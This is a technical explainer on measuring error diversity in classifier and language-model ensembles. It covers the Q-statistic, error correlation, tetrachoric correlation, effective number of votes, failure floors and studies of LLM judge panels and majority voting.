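*Q* also depends on how many easy inputs are in the test set. Adding 10,000 inputs that both A and B get right raises *Q* from 0.85 to 0.92, because each of the ten shared mistakes can now be paired with twice as many shared successes. The correlation rises only from 0.091 to 0.095, and *D* halves. Duplicating every input that A gets wrong leaves *Q* unchanged but raises the correlation to 0.12. Pohle and colleagues describe the general property that multiplying a whole row or column of the table by a constant does not change *Q*. This property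 helps when a benchmark oversamples one model's known failures, but not when the benchmark is padded with easy questions.

### What happens when a cell is empty

If A and B had no mistakes in common, $N_{00}$ would be zero and *Q* would be −1, the most diverse score possible. With one shared mistake, *Q* would be exactly 0, and with two it would be 0.34. The correlation would go from −0.01 to 0 to 0.01. Under independence, A and B would share one mistake on average, and more than a third of the time they would share none. A perfect *Q* can therefore come from two quite ordinary independent classifiers. (How much *Q* varies by chance bears directly on where to set a cut-off.)

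An empty cell can also push *Q* to the other extreme. Suppose A is wrong on 100 inputs and a more accurate classifier is wrong on only ten, all of them among A's 100. The more accurate classifier is never wrong where A is right, so *Q* is 1, the same as for two identical classifiers. Yet it is right on 90 of A's mistakes, and the correlation between their errors is 0.31.

If one member makes no mistakes, both products are zero and *Q* is undefined. This can easily happen with reliable systems. Six of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs never failed in a million runs, so *Q* would be undefined for any pair that included one of them.

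Software sometimes hides the problem. The statistical package described in R Documentation's *tetrachoric* replaces an empty cell with 0.5 before it estimates a related measure. Doing the same for *Q* would change the score for A and B with no shared mistakes from −1 to −0.34. The score would be about two thirds smaller in size only because half an input that was never observed had been added to the data.

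### Why worse models disagree more

A disagreement puts one mistake on the combined record of two members, and a double fault puts two. Dividing by two members gives an identity that holds for any pair, and also for averages over all pairs:

$$\text{mean error rate} = D + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{disagreement}$$

For A and B, the disagreement rate is 0.1% + 0.9% = 1%. Two classifiers' disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates, so two that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of inputs. Selecting for high disagreement therefore favors less accurate classifiers.

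Suppose an engineer replaces B with a classifier that is wrong on 1,000 inputs, including 90 of A's 100 mistakes. The new classifier is nearly useless as a backup for A. *D* rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, and *Q* from 0.85 to 0.98. Disagreement also rises, from 1.8% to 9.2%, which could be mistaken for a fivefold gain in diversity, but the two classifiers disagree mostly on inputs where A is right and the new one is wrong.

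The same happens in larger ensembles. Tang, Suganthan and Yao (2006), in *An analysis of diversity measures*, derive the highest average disagreement that *L* members of mean accuracy *P* can have:

$$\frac{2L\,P(1-P)}{L-1}$$

For ten members, the maximum average disagreement between pairs is 20% at an accuracy of 0.9 and 53% at an accuracy of 0.6. Disagreement reaches this maximum when the same number of members are wrong on every input. At an accuracy of 0.9, only one member is wrong each time, so the majority vote never fails. But an ensemble with an accuracy of 0.4 has six members wrong on every input, so its vote always fails even though it is as diverse as its accuracy permits.

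Disagreement does not have to rise when its ceiling does, because bad models can be wrong on the same inputs. Tang and colleagues conclude that an ensemble can become more diverse without losing accuracy. With real models, though, a diversity score can be little more than an error rate. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested a close relative of disagreement, the share of inputs on which at least one member of a pair is wrong. This equals twice the mean error rate minus *D*. Across all three-member ensembles from pools of 20 to 30 language models, its rank correlation with the mean error rate was between 0.967 and 0.991 on three benchmarks. The ensemble this score ranked as most diverse would therefore have been very close to the least accurate one.

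### Measures of the whole ensemble

Six of Kuncheva and Whitaker's ten measures use the number of members that are wrong on each input, rather than starting from pairs of members. In the example with three classifiers and 30 objects, all three classifiers are right on seven objects, exactly one is wrong on ten, exactly two are wrong on 13, and all three are never wrong together.

Most of the six still contain nothing beyond what the pairs already show. The *Kohavi–Wolpert variance* multiplies the number of right members by the number of wrong members on each input, divides by *L*², and averages over the inputs. Since right members times wrong members is the number of disagreeing pairs, the result is always disagreement multiplied by (*L* − 1)/2*L*. For three members, that is a third of the disagreement rate. The ensemble version of *kappa* is also a rescaling of disagreement, adjusted for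 mean accuracy: with $\bar{p}$ for that accuracy, it is $1 - \text{disagreement}/(2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}))$. (It isn't in general the mean of the pairwise kappas, so papers that report "kappa" may mean different numbers.)

*Difficulty* is the variance, across inputs, of the share of members that are right. Kuncheva and Whitaker illustrate it with seven classifiers of accuracy 0.6. If the classifiers are identical, each input is either easy for all or hard for all, and the variance is 0.240. If they are independent, it is 0.034, and if they tend to err on different inputs, it can be as low as 0.004. The variance in the Eckhardt–Lee model is similar, but it would be zero for independent programs. Difficulty stays above zero here because seven members are too few to average out chance. The measure adds an intuitive picture of easy and hard inputs, but for a given number of members it depends only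 on the mean error rate and *D*.

*Generalized diversity* is one minus *D* divided by the mean error rate. If we pick one error at random from all the members' errors, generalized diversity is the chance that another randomly picked member gets that input right. It is 0.64 for the three classifiers and 0.90 for A and B. It is probably the easiest of the ten measures to explain to someone who wants to know whether one member can cover for another, and again it can be computed from pairs of members alone.

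Tang and colleagues show that disagreement, *D*, Kohavi–Wolpert variance, kappa, generalized diversity and difficulty all depend only on the members' mean accuracy and the average squared number of wrong members per input. All six therefore rank ensembles of the same size and mean accuracy in the same order, so reporting several of them adds no evidence.

The remaining two measures can add information. *Coincident failure diversity* is an average score over the inputs that at least one member gets wrong. An input scores 1 if exactly one member is wrong and 0 if all are, with even steps in between. For the three classifiers, ten objects score 1 and 13 score 0.5, for an average of 0.72. Some algebra shows that this average depends only on the size of the ensemble, the mean error rate, and how many inputs every member gets right. If there are three or more members, that last number can't be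 worked out from pairs alone. Despite its name, the measure doesn't show how often all members fail.

*Entropy*, as Kuncheva and Whitaker define it, is the size of the minority divided by the largest minority possible, averaged over all inputs. With three members, every split is two against one, so entropy is 1.5 times disagreement. With four or more members, entropy weights even and lopsided splits differently from disagreement. Entropy doesn't depend on which side is right. It reaches its maximum of 1 both when two members are always right and the third always wrong, in which case the vote never fails, and when two are always wrong and the third always right, in which case the vote always fails. *Q*, correlation, disagreement and kappa also stay the same if right and wrong are swapped, whereas *D*, generalized diversity and coincident failure diversity change because they count mistakes.

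### Latent correlation

Some studies of language models report a third kind of correlation, which is usually much higher than the ordinary one. *Tetrachoric correlation*, which Karl Pearson proposed in 1900, assumes that each model has a hidden, continuous score for how well it handles each input, that these scores follow a bell curve, and that the model is wrong whenever its score falls below a threshold. A model with a 1% error rate has its threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between two models' hidden scores that would produce the observed number of joint errors.

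The tetrachoric correlation for A and B is about 0.43. The ordinary correlation is only 0.09 because reducing the scores to right or wrong throws away most of the information. Two models may find the same inputs somewhat difficult, but if both are usually still right, the records don't show this. Ekström (2011), in *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate*, notes that the two correlations differ most when the events are very rare or very common. This is relevant here because accurate models rarely make errors.

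*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) applies a model of this type to language models. Each language model's hidden score combines a component shared by all the models with an independent component of its own. For a given value of the shared component, the models' errors are independent, as in Eckhardt and Lee's account of uneven difficulty. With the figures for A and B, each classifier would have a 0.1% chance of being wrong on an input of average difficulty and a 9% chance on one whose shared component is two standard deviations worse.

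Yule objected to the hidden scores from the beginning. He wrote of the best-known data, which concerned smallpox, that "all those who have died of small-pox are all equally dead". Pearson and his colleague David Heron replied in nearly 200 pages that death and recovery measured the severity of the attack, which is continuous, and that Yule's own coefficient was "wholly fallacious". The hidden score is easier to defend for AI models than it was for smallpox, although the bell curve is still an assumption. A language model that answers the same question many times may be wrong in 5% of its answers or in 60%, so it makes sense to ask how close it was to failing.

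Ekström concludes that the quarrel matters little, because for given error rates each value of the ordinary correlation corresponds to exactly one tetrachoric value, and both are zero under independence. This is fair if the only question is whether errors are associated and in which direction, but the choice of coefficient matters when the number goes into a formula. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems and found an average ordinary correlation of 0.53 and an average tetrachoric correlation of 0.78. With 0.78, a bell-curve model predicts that all 67 models fail together on 2.1% of problems, still below the observed 5.2%. An earlier version of the analysis used 0.53 by mistake, which gives only 0.16%. Chen warns that studies of language models routinely overlook the distinction.

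### Why Kuncheva and Whitaker recommended Q

Kuncheva and Whitaker preferred *Q* mainly because it is easy to interpret and calculate. Of their ten measures, only *Q*, error correlation and kappa are zero under independence and negative when members tend to make mistakes on different inputs. The lowest possible values of correlation and kappa depend on the number of members and their accuracy. For A and B, that minimum is −0.01, so both measures would be barely below zero even if A and B shared no mistakes. *Q* can reach −1 for three members if each is right at least two thirds of the time, because their mistakes can then all fall on different inputs. Calculating *Q* also requires no square root. Kuncheva and Whitaker also favoured *Q* because an earlier paper by the same group had linked it to the best and worst accuracy that a majority vote can have.

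Ease of calculation is no longer much of a reason to choose *Q*, because free software such as the Python library described in DESlib's *Diversity* calculates *Q*, correlation, disagreement and *D* from the correct answers and two models' predictions. Ease of interpretation is a stronger reason, and Pohle and colleagues' later analysis supports it, since *Q* can reach its limits whatever the error rates. But only the limits and zero are easy to interpret. Readers can infer little about the number of joint failures from a value such as 0.85 without the error rates, and when the models are accurate, a handful of inputs can determine that value.

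On real data, Kuncheva and Whitaker found only weak links between any of the ten measures and the benefit of voting. Their reasons for choosing the Q-statistic did not include predictive power, and they called their choice of a best measure speculative.

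## How much does another model help when errors are correlated?

*Q* and the error correlation measure how much the members' mistakes overlap, but not how many vote failures a larger ensemble would avoid. That number depends on how often the current vote is close and how the new members vote in those cases.

### An exact test for two new members

As the car's extra pair of classifiers showed, two newcomers to an odd-sized ensemble matter only where the old margin was a single vote and both vote against the majority. The gain in accuracy is therefore

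$$\text{gain} = P(\text{wrong by one, both newcomers right}) - P(\text{right by one, both newcomers wrong})$$

This holds no matter how strongly the errors are correlated, as long as each vote is counted as either right or wrong. An engineer with a labelled test set can count both kinds of input directly.

Adding weak classifiers does harm because close wins usually outnumber close losses. The car's three independent classifiers win by one vote on 243 frames in 1,000 and lose by one on 27. Suppose the two independent classifiers added to them are each right only 70% of the time, instead of 90%. Both are right on 49% of the 27 close losses, which corrects about 13 frames. Both are wrong on 9% of the 243 close wins, which spoils about 22. The ensemble's accuracy falls from 0.972 to 0.963, even though each added classifier is usually right.

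If all errors are independent and the existing members have equal accuracy *p*, the ratio of close wins to close losses is *p* to 1 − *p*, whatever the size of the ensemble. Two newcomers therefore help only if the product of their odds of being right exceeds the odds for a single existing member. If existing members are 90% accurate, their odds are 9 to 1, so two equally accurate newcomers each need odds better than 3 to 1, or an accuracy above 75%. If existing members are 99% accurate, the newcomers need about 91%.

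With correlated errors, the newcomers' overall accuracy no longer settles the matter, because the inputs on which the vote is close tend to be harder than average. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works out the case in which all members have the same chance *p* of being right about a given input and err independently on that input, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model. A close win among 2*k* + 1 members has probability $\binom{2k+1}{k+1}p^{k+1}(1-p)^k$, and two wrong newcomers multiply this by (1 − *p*)². The close losses mirror this. Subtracting one from the other gives the change in accuracy on that input when two members join:

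$$\binom{2k+1}{k+1}\,[p(1-p)]^{k+1}\,(2p-1)$$

Only the last factor can be negative, so it determines whether more members help or do harm. They help on inputs where each member is right more than half the time and do harm where each is right less than half the time. The middle factor shrinks as the ensemble grows, quickly if *p* is near 0 or 1 and slowly if *p* is near one half, so later additions to a large ensemble mainly affect inputs where each member is right about half the time.

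In the low-sun example, each classifier is wrong with probability 0.05 on each of 900 easy frames and 0.55 on each of 100 hard ones. Going from three classifiers to five prevents about 5.5 failures on the easy frames and adds 1.8 on the hard ones, so the total falls from 64.0 to 60.4. Going from five to seven prevents only 0.9 on the easy frames, where few failures remain, and adds 1.5 on the hard ones. The total rises to 61.0, and to 62.2 with nine classifiers. The best size for this ensemble is five, even though every classifier is 90% accurate.

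Real models have produced such curves. As Liu notes, a group led by Lingjiao Chen reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5's accuracy on physics questions rose and then fell as more of its answers went into the vote.

### The effective number of votes

A popular shortcut replaces the correlated ensemble with a smaller independent one. Score each member 1 if it is wrong about an input and 0 if it is right. With error rate *q*, each score has variance *q*(1 − *q*). If every pair of members has error correlation *r*, each pair has covariance *rq*(1 − *q*). The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, and with *n* members there are *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, since each pair counts twice. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the share of members that are wrong:

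$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{share wrong}) = \frac{q(1-q)}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

For *m* independent members the variance would be *q*(1 − *q*)/*m*. The two are equal when

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

This *m* is the effective number of votes. Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling uses the same correction for respondents whose answers resemble each other. For positive *r*, the effective number never exceeds 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.25, three members count as two votes, nine count as three, and an ensemble of any size counts as at most four.

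In experiments with language models, the effective number of independent votes is often close to one or two. *Unanimously Bullish* examined trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek in 2026 and found an error correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if their errors had been independent. The 64.9% figure implies that the average model was right about 60% of the time, so the majority vote was no more accurate than the average model.

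The same holds for repeated answers from a single model. In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small open models answer grade-school mathematics problems 32 times each. Correlations between answers ranged from about 0.45 to 0.59, which made 32 answers equivalent to between 1.7 and 2.1 independent votes. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, was right 79.2% of the time with a single answer, 81.6% with a vote of six answers, and 81.9% with a vote of 32. The binomial formula, which assumes independent errors, predicts 100.0% for the 32-answer vote.

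Correlated errors helped Mistral-7B's vote. About 43% of the model's single answers were right, and the binomial formula, which assumes independent errors, predicts that a vote of 32 answers would be right 20.6% of the time. But the vote was right on 42.4% of problems, because the mistakes were concentrated on some problems and left a reliable majority of correct answers on others.

Yu and colleagues also tried to lower the correlation by using a differently structured prompt for each of eight answers. The correlation fell in 55 of 60 combinations of model and benchmark. The average drop across all 60 was 16%, which added about 0.3 effective votes. Accuracy changed little, rising in some cases and falling in others.

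### Nine judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement for a mixed ensemble. Language models often judge other models' output, and a panel of different models is supposed to cancel out their individual quirks. Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common human label counted as the right answer.

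The judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. The error correlation averaged 0.39 over the 36 pairs of judges, which gives 2.18 effective votes, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Kohli also calculated the figure for every smaller panel that the nine judges could form:

| Judges | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | Limit of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes (average) | 1.45 | 1.69 | 1.96 | 2.09 | 2.18 | 2.56 |

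The last four judges together add 0.22 votes. The limit is a forecast for adding models whose errors are as correlated as those of these nine, so it would not hold for a new model with unusual errors.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges. On two similar datasets and a test of preferences between chatbot answers, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Changing the wording of the prompt or the order of the labels hardly affected the effective number of votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. A seven-member panel with only the best judge from each developer had 1.93 effective votes. Kohli attributes this to the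 strongest judges making their mistakes on the same hard items.

For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the panel more accurate. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o. That gain is weaker evidence than it seems, because its confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 2.6 points and it is the largest of nine comparisons. Removing one judge also leaves an even number, so ties become more common.

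Ambiguous questions probably account for some of the correlation. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs, and 36 of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong came from the third on which annotators disagreed most. But even on the 179 clear pairs, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 5.8 on the same data, but the comparison favours the humans, because a mistake that most annotators shared would have been counted as the right answer.

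For these judges, the effective number is a fair guide to the accuracy of the vote. The average judge was right on 67.5% of pairs. Under the binomial formula, two independent judges with ties settled by a coin toss would also reach 67.5%, and three would reach about 75%. The panel's 72.0% lies in between, as 2.18 votes would suggest. (The formula ignores the third label, so the match is only approximate.)

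### How low can vote failure go?

The effective number is much less reliable for rare failures. It matches the spread of the share of wrong votes around its average, but a vote fails only when that share passes one half. In the low-sun example, the effective number rises with every new classifier, from 2.5 with five to 2.8 with seven, while the vote gets worse.

If members are again alike and err independently on any given input, Condorcet's theorem implies that a growing ensemble's vote ends up right on inputs where each member is right more than half the time, and wrong where each is right less than half the time. The failure floor, which is the limit of the failure rate as members are added, is therefore the proportion of inputs on which each member is more likely to be wrong than right, plus half the proportion on which the odds are exactly even.

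A very large ensemble of the low-sun classifiers would fail on 10% of frames, as often as a single classifier, because each classifier is wrong with probability 0.55 on all 100 hard frames. This limit is only loosely a floor, since five classifiers fail less often. If the probability on hard frames were 0.45 instead, there would be no floor. A large enough ensemble would almost never fail, even though errors would still have a correlation of 0.18, which caps the effective number of votes at 5.7. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states the general rule that shared causes of error produce a floor exactly when they can make members more likely to be wrong than right, so correlation alone is not enough.

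Common causes can also set a low floor that is hard to notice. Suppose 1% of inputs defeat every member, for example because the camera lens is covered, and on the rest each member is wrong independently 5% of the time. A single member is wrong on 1% + 99% × 5% = 5.95% of inputs. For larger ensembles, the binomial formula applies to the other 99%, and the 1% is added in full:

| Members | With the common cause | Independent, same accuracy |
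|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.95% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 1.72% | 1.02% |
| 5 | 1.11% | 0.19% |
| 7 | 1.02% | 0.04% |
| Floor | 1.00% | 0% |

An error correlation of only 0.16 would reassure many engineers, and it allows up to 6.3 effective votes. Independent ensembles of five and seven fail on 0.19% and 0.04% of inputs, so a designer who trusted the effective number would expect a failure rate between those two. The true rate never drops below 1%. The test for new members explains why. The vote is never close on inputs that every member gets wrong, so adding two more models can't change the result, even if both are right. With seven members, these inputs make up 98% of all failures.

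### A floor from shared difficulty

Inputs usually range from easy to hard without a sharp break. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* derives a floor for that case from the hidden scores behind tetrachoric correlation. Each member's score on an input is

$$\sqrt{\lambda}\,U + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,\xi$$

where *U* is the shared component, *ξ* is the member's own, and *λ* is the latent correlation between two members' scores. The threshold below which a member is wrong is $\Phi^{-1}(q)$. Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation.

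For a given *U*, a member's own component is as likely to be positive as negative. The member is therefore more likely wrong than right exactly when the shared part, √*λ* *U*, is below the threshold. The probability of that is the failure floor:

$$\text{floor} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(q)}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\right)$$

For members that are wrong 10% of the time, the threshold is −1.28. With a latent correlation of 0.5, dividing the threshold by √0.5 gives −1.81, and Φ(−1.81) is 0.035, so the vote's failure rate levels off near 3.5% as members are added. If the members are alike and both answers are equally likely to be correct, no other way of combining the votes gets below this rate.

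Inserting the ordinary correlation, which is about 0.25 here, would wrongly give a floor of 0.5%.

The low-sun classifiers have the same error rate and the same ordinary correlation, 0.25, but their floor is almost three times as high:

| Members | Independent | Shared bell-curve component | Low-sun frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
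| 7 | 0.3% | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Floor | 0% | 3.5% | 10.0% |

The last two columns are hard to tell apart up to five members, so an engineer who had tested ensembles of one, three and five could not safely predict the limit of either. Liu proves that no finite set of ensemble sizes determines the limit without an assumption about how difficulty varies. For example, small ensembles are right about half the time whether each member is right on every input with probability 0.51 or 0.49, but very large ensembles are nearly always right in the first case and nearly always wrong in the second.

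### Where do real ensembles level off?

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* fitted the bell-curve model to 12 language models answering true-or-false medical questions and found an average latent correlation of 0.55. The fitted model also reproduced how often a given number of the language models were wrong together. A bell-curve model fit Chen's 67 models less well, since all 67 failed together more than twice as often as it predicted. The tail of the distribution, which matters most for safety, may therefore be heavier than the formula assumes.

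On film reviews, where the models were 91–96% accurate, the average latent correlation was 0.90. By the formula, if each model is wrong 6% of the time, an ensemble with that correlation cannot get its error rate below about 5.1%, however many models vote.

On the medical questions, the lowest average error rate was 16.3%, with five carefully selected models, compared with about 16.9% for the best single model in one typical run. The error rate rose again as more models were added. That rise is not good evidence for a floor, because the study used data to choose an answer for each pattern of votes instead of taking a plain majority vote. Twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns, and many of them rarely or never occurred in the data. According to the paper, this shortage of data caused much of the rise in errors.

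*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested the theory on teams of up to 30 copies of the same model, using 13 open models and five sets of questions. Estimating how often each model gave each answer to a question, and assuming that its answers were otherwise independent, predicted the accuracy of the vote to within half a percentage point on average. On grade-school mathematics, single answers were right 34.3% of the time and votes of five were right 34.1% of the time, although at least one of 30 answers was right on 54.4% of the problems. Most of the models had to answer before explaining their reasoning, which probably kept their accuracy low. Teams of different models did better than their average member on such questions, but not their strongest.

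They also give a simple limit on what voting can achieve when there are two possible answers. If a model is right about an input with probability *p*, unlimited voting moves its accuracy on that input to either 1 or 0. Where voting helps, it adds 1 − *p*, and where it does harm, it removes *p*. In both cases the change is at most 2*p*(1 − *p*). The average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all inputs equals *P*(1 − *P*)(1 − *r*), where *P* is the model's overall accuracy and *r* the error correlation, so

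$$|\text{change from unlimited voting}| \le 2P(1-P)(1-r)$$

For a model with an accuracy of 0.8 and an error correlation of 0.9, voting can raise accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points. This limit is of little use at low correlations. For the low-sun classifiers, it is 13.5 points, which is more than their entire error rate.

Records of individual votes show that in most failures of the two mixed ensembles with published figures, at least one model was right but outvoted. Manrique and colleagues found that at least one of their 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, so every model was wrong in at most about a tenth of the vote's failures. For Kohli's judges, the share was about 18% (51 of 280). These ensembles resemble the low-sun example more than the covered lens, and adding members that mostly side with the current majority would not correct the failures.

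### Predicting a large ensemble from a small one

Earlier work on image classifiers was more hopeful. *How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to forecast a large ensemble's failure rate from only three trained networks. The method first squares the share of members that are wrong on each input, then averages over inputs. This gives the probability that two members drawn at random, possibly the same one twice, are both wrong. In a large ensemble, it is nearly equal to the double-fault rate *D*.

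Dividing the rate at which more than half the members are wrong by this average gives a ratio that they call *polarization*. It can be anywhere from 0 to 4, so in principle *D* says little about vote failure. In practice the ratio was remarkably stable. Kim, Hodgkinson and colleagues conjectured that it stays below 4/3 for independently trained neural networks that fit their training data perfectly, and all but one of the ensembles of that kind that they tested did. With two possible answers, setting the ratio to 4/3 gives a forecast for *n* members with average error rate *q*:

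$$\text{vote failure} \approx \frac{4}{3}\left[\frac{q}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)D\right]$$

As *n* grows, the forecast levels off at four thirds of *D*. A version of the forecast for more than two possible answers, calculated from three networks, closely matched the actual failure rates of larger ensembles on five image datasets.

The conjecture does not cover language models, but their published error rates and correlations allow a rough check of the two-answer formula, which is surprisingly accurate for a rule of thumb from image recognition. For Kohli's panel of nine judges, it gives an error rate of 27.5%, and the panel failed on 28.0% of pairs. For the 32-answer votes that Yu and colleagues studied, it gives about 18.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 59% for Mistral-7B, and the actual rates were 18.1% and 57.6%.

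The formula can still be badly wrong. For a very large ensemble of low-sun classifiers, it predicts 4.3% when the true rate is 10%. With the covered lens, it predicts 1.7% when the true rate is 1%. In the three language-model cases, the vote failed on between 18% and 58% of inputs, so these cases are not evidence about systems that rarely fail.

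## Can equal pairwise scores hide different failure rates?

A forecast based on *D* was close for three language-model ensembles but badly wrong for the low-sun classifiers. Two ensembles can match on every pairwise measure and still fail at very different rates, so a better pairwise formula would not fix this. The smallest examples come from Kuncheva and colleagues, who listed the 28 ways three classifiers can each get 6 of 10 objects right.

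### Three ensembles with the same pair tables

Call the classifiers A, B and C. Cases 14, 19 and 21 in the list distribute the right answers like this:

| Who is right | Majority vote | Case 14 | Case 19 | Case 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | right | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A and B only | right | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C only | right | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C only | right | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A only | wrong | 0 | 1 | 2 |
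| B only | wrong | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C only | wrong | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Nobody | wrong | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Objects the majority gets right** | | **8** | **6** | **4** |

In every column, A, B and C are each right on six objects. In each pair, both classifiers are right on four objects, both are wrong on two, and each is right while the other is wrong on two. *Q* is therefore (4 × 2 − 2 × 2) / (4 × 2 + 2 × 2) = 1/3 for every pair in all three cases. The error correlation is 1/6, disagreement is 40% and *D* is 20%. Yet the majority vote gets eight objects right in case 14 and only four in case 21, compared with six for any single classifier.

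Nine of the ten measures that Kuncheva and Whitaker later compared have the same value in all three cases. The exception is coincident failure diversity, which also depends on how many objects every member gets right. It is 0.75 in case 14, 0.64 in case 19 and 0.50 in case 21.

Exchanging four objects turns case 21 into case 19. The four removed are one that all three classifiers get right and, for each of A, B and C, one that only that classifier gets right. The four added are one that all three get wrong and, for each pair, one that only that pair gets right. In both sets, any two classifiers are both right on one object, both wrong on one, and disagree on the other two, with each right once. The table for each pair therefore stays the same, but the majority is right on three of the four added objects, compared with one of the four removed. A second exchange gives case 14.

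The same exchange connects many other cases in the list. Of the 28 cases, 15 share all their pair tables with at least one other case. Whenever two cases share these tables, the majority vote classifies two or four more objects correctly in one than in the other. The 15 include all five cases in which the vote does worse than a single classifier, and each of those five has the same pair tables as a case in which the vote beats the 64.8% expected from independent classifiers.

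*Q* tends to be lower when the majority vote does better. It averages −0.12 over the 12 cases that beat independent voting and 0.29 over the other 16. Kuncheva and colleagues repeated the enumeration with 100 objects, which allows 36,151 cases, and the averages were similar (−0.11 and 0.23). But individual cases can be far from the trend. In case 25, *Q* is 0.88 for every pair and the majority gets seven objects right, while in case 21 *Q* is 0.33 and the majority gets four. Even three identical classifiers, whose *Q* is 1, get six.

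Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, found that voting helps most when all pairs have the same negative dependence. The enumeration of 28 cases shows that equal negative dependence does not guarantee the best result. In the best case, every pair has a *Q* of −0.5 and the vote gets nine objects right, but in another case with the same pair tables it gets seven.

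### The number that the pairs leave open

Counting joint errors shows what is missing. Let $E_2$ be the share of inputs on which exactly two of three members are wrong, and *F* the all-wrong rate. Adding the joint-error rates of the three pairs gives 3*D*. An input with exactly two wrong members counts towards one pair, and an input with three wrong members counts towards all three pairs, so

$$3D = E_2 + 3F$$

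A majority vote fails on both kinds of input, which makes its failure rate $E_2 + F$. Substituting for $E_2$ gives

$$\text{vote failure} = 3D - 2F$$

This holds for any three members, regardless of their error rates or how their errors are correlated, as long as each vote counts as right or wrong. In all three cases above, 3*D* is 0.6. *F* is 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which gives failure rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, as in the table.

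Whenever all three members are wrong, any two of them are, so *F* can't be larger than *D*. It can't be negative either. Hence

$$D \le \text{vote failure} \le 3D$$

If *D* is 1%, a vote among three members fails on 1% to 3% of inputs. The rate is 1% when every joint error involves all three members, and 3% when none does.

Knowing the mean error rate *q* can narrow the range. If *q* is less than 2*D*, all three members must be wrong together on some inputs to produce that many joint errors, and the upper limit drops to 2*q* − *D*. In cases 25 and 26, for example, *q* is 40% and *D* is 30%, so the vote's failure rate must be between 30% and 50%, rather than between 30% and 90%. The actual rate is 30% in case 25 and 50% in case 26.

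Kuncheva and colleagues also tried a measure that uses all three members at once. It multiplies the counts of the four patterns with an odd number of right answers, does the same for the four patterns with an even number, and divides the difference between the products by their sum. The measure puts cases 14, 19 and 21 in the right order, with values of −1, 0.5 and 1. But it is undefined in 13 of the 28 cases because both products are zero, and it equals 1 both for case 21 and for a case in which the majority gets seven objects right. They found it less useful than they might have expected. For three members, *D* and *F* together already give the exact failure rate.

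### Why more all-wrong inputs can help a vote

The minus sign in front of *F* means that, for a given *D*, the vote fails less often when every member is wrong on more inputs. An input with three wrong members accounts for three joint errors and an input with two wrong members accounts for one, but each causes one failed vote. If the total number of joint errors is fixed, concentrating them on a few inputs therefore leaves fewer failed votes.

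This does not mean that an engineer could improve a vote by making members worse. If two members are wrong on an input and the third becomes wrong too, the vote still fails on that input, as it did before. *F* and *D* both rise, and the two changes cancel out.

A different decision rule reverses the ranking. Suppose the ten objects are obstacles and a car uses the three classifiers to detect them. If the car brakes whenever at least one classifier raises an alarm, it misses an obstacle only when all three miss it, so the share of missed obstacles is *F*.

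| Obstacles missed out of ten | Case 14 | Case 19 | Case 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes on two alarms | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Car brakes on one alarm | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Case 14 is the best of the three for a majority vote and the worst for the single-alarm rule. An engineer who had only the pairwise scores could not choose between these ensembles for either rule. (The choice of rule itself would also depend on false alarms, which these ten obstacles don't cover.)

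An operator who didn't know the correct answers couldn't tell the three cases apart by counting split votes either, because in each case the classifiers are unanimous on four objects and split two to one on six. In case 14, the majority is right in all six splits, but two of the four unanimous votes are wrong. In case 21, the lone dissenter is right in all six splits, and all four unanimous votes are right.

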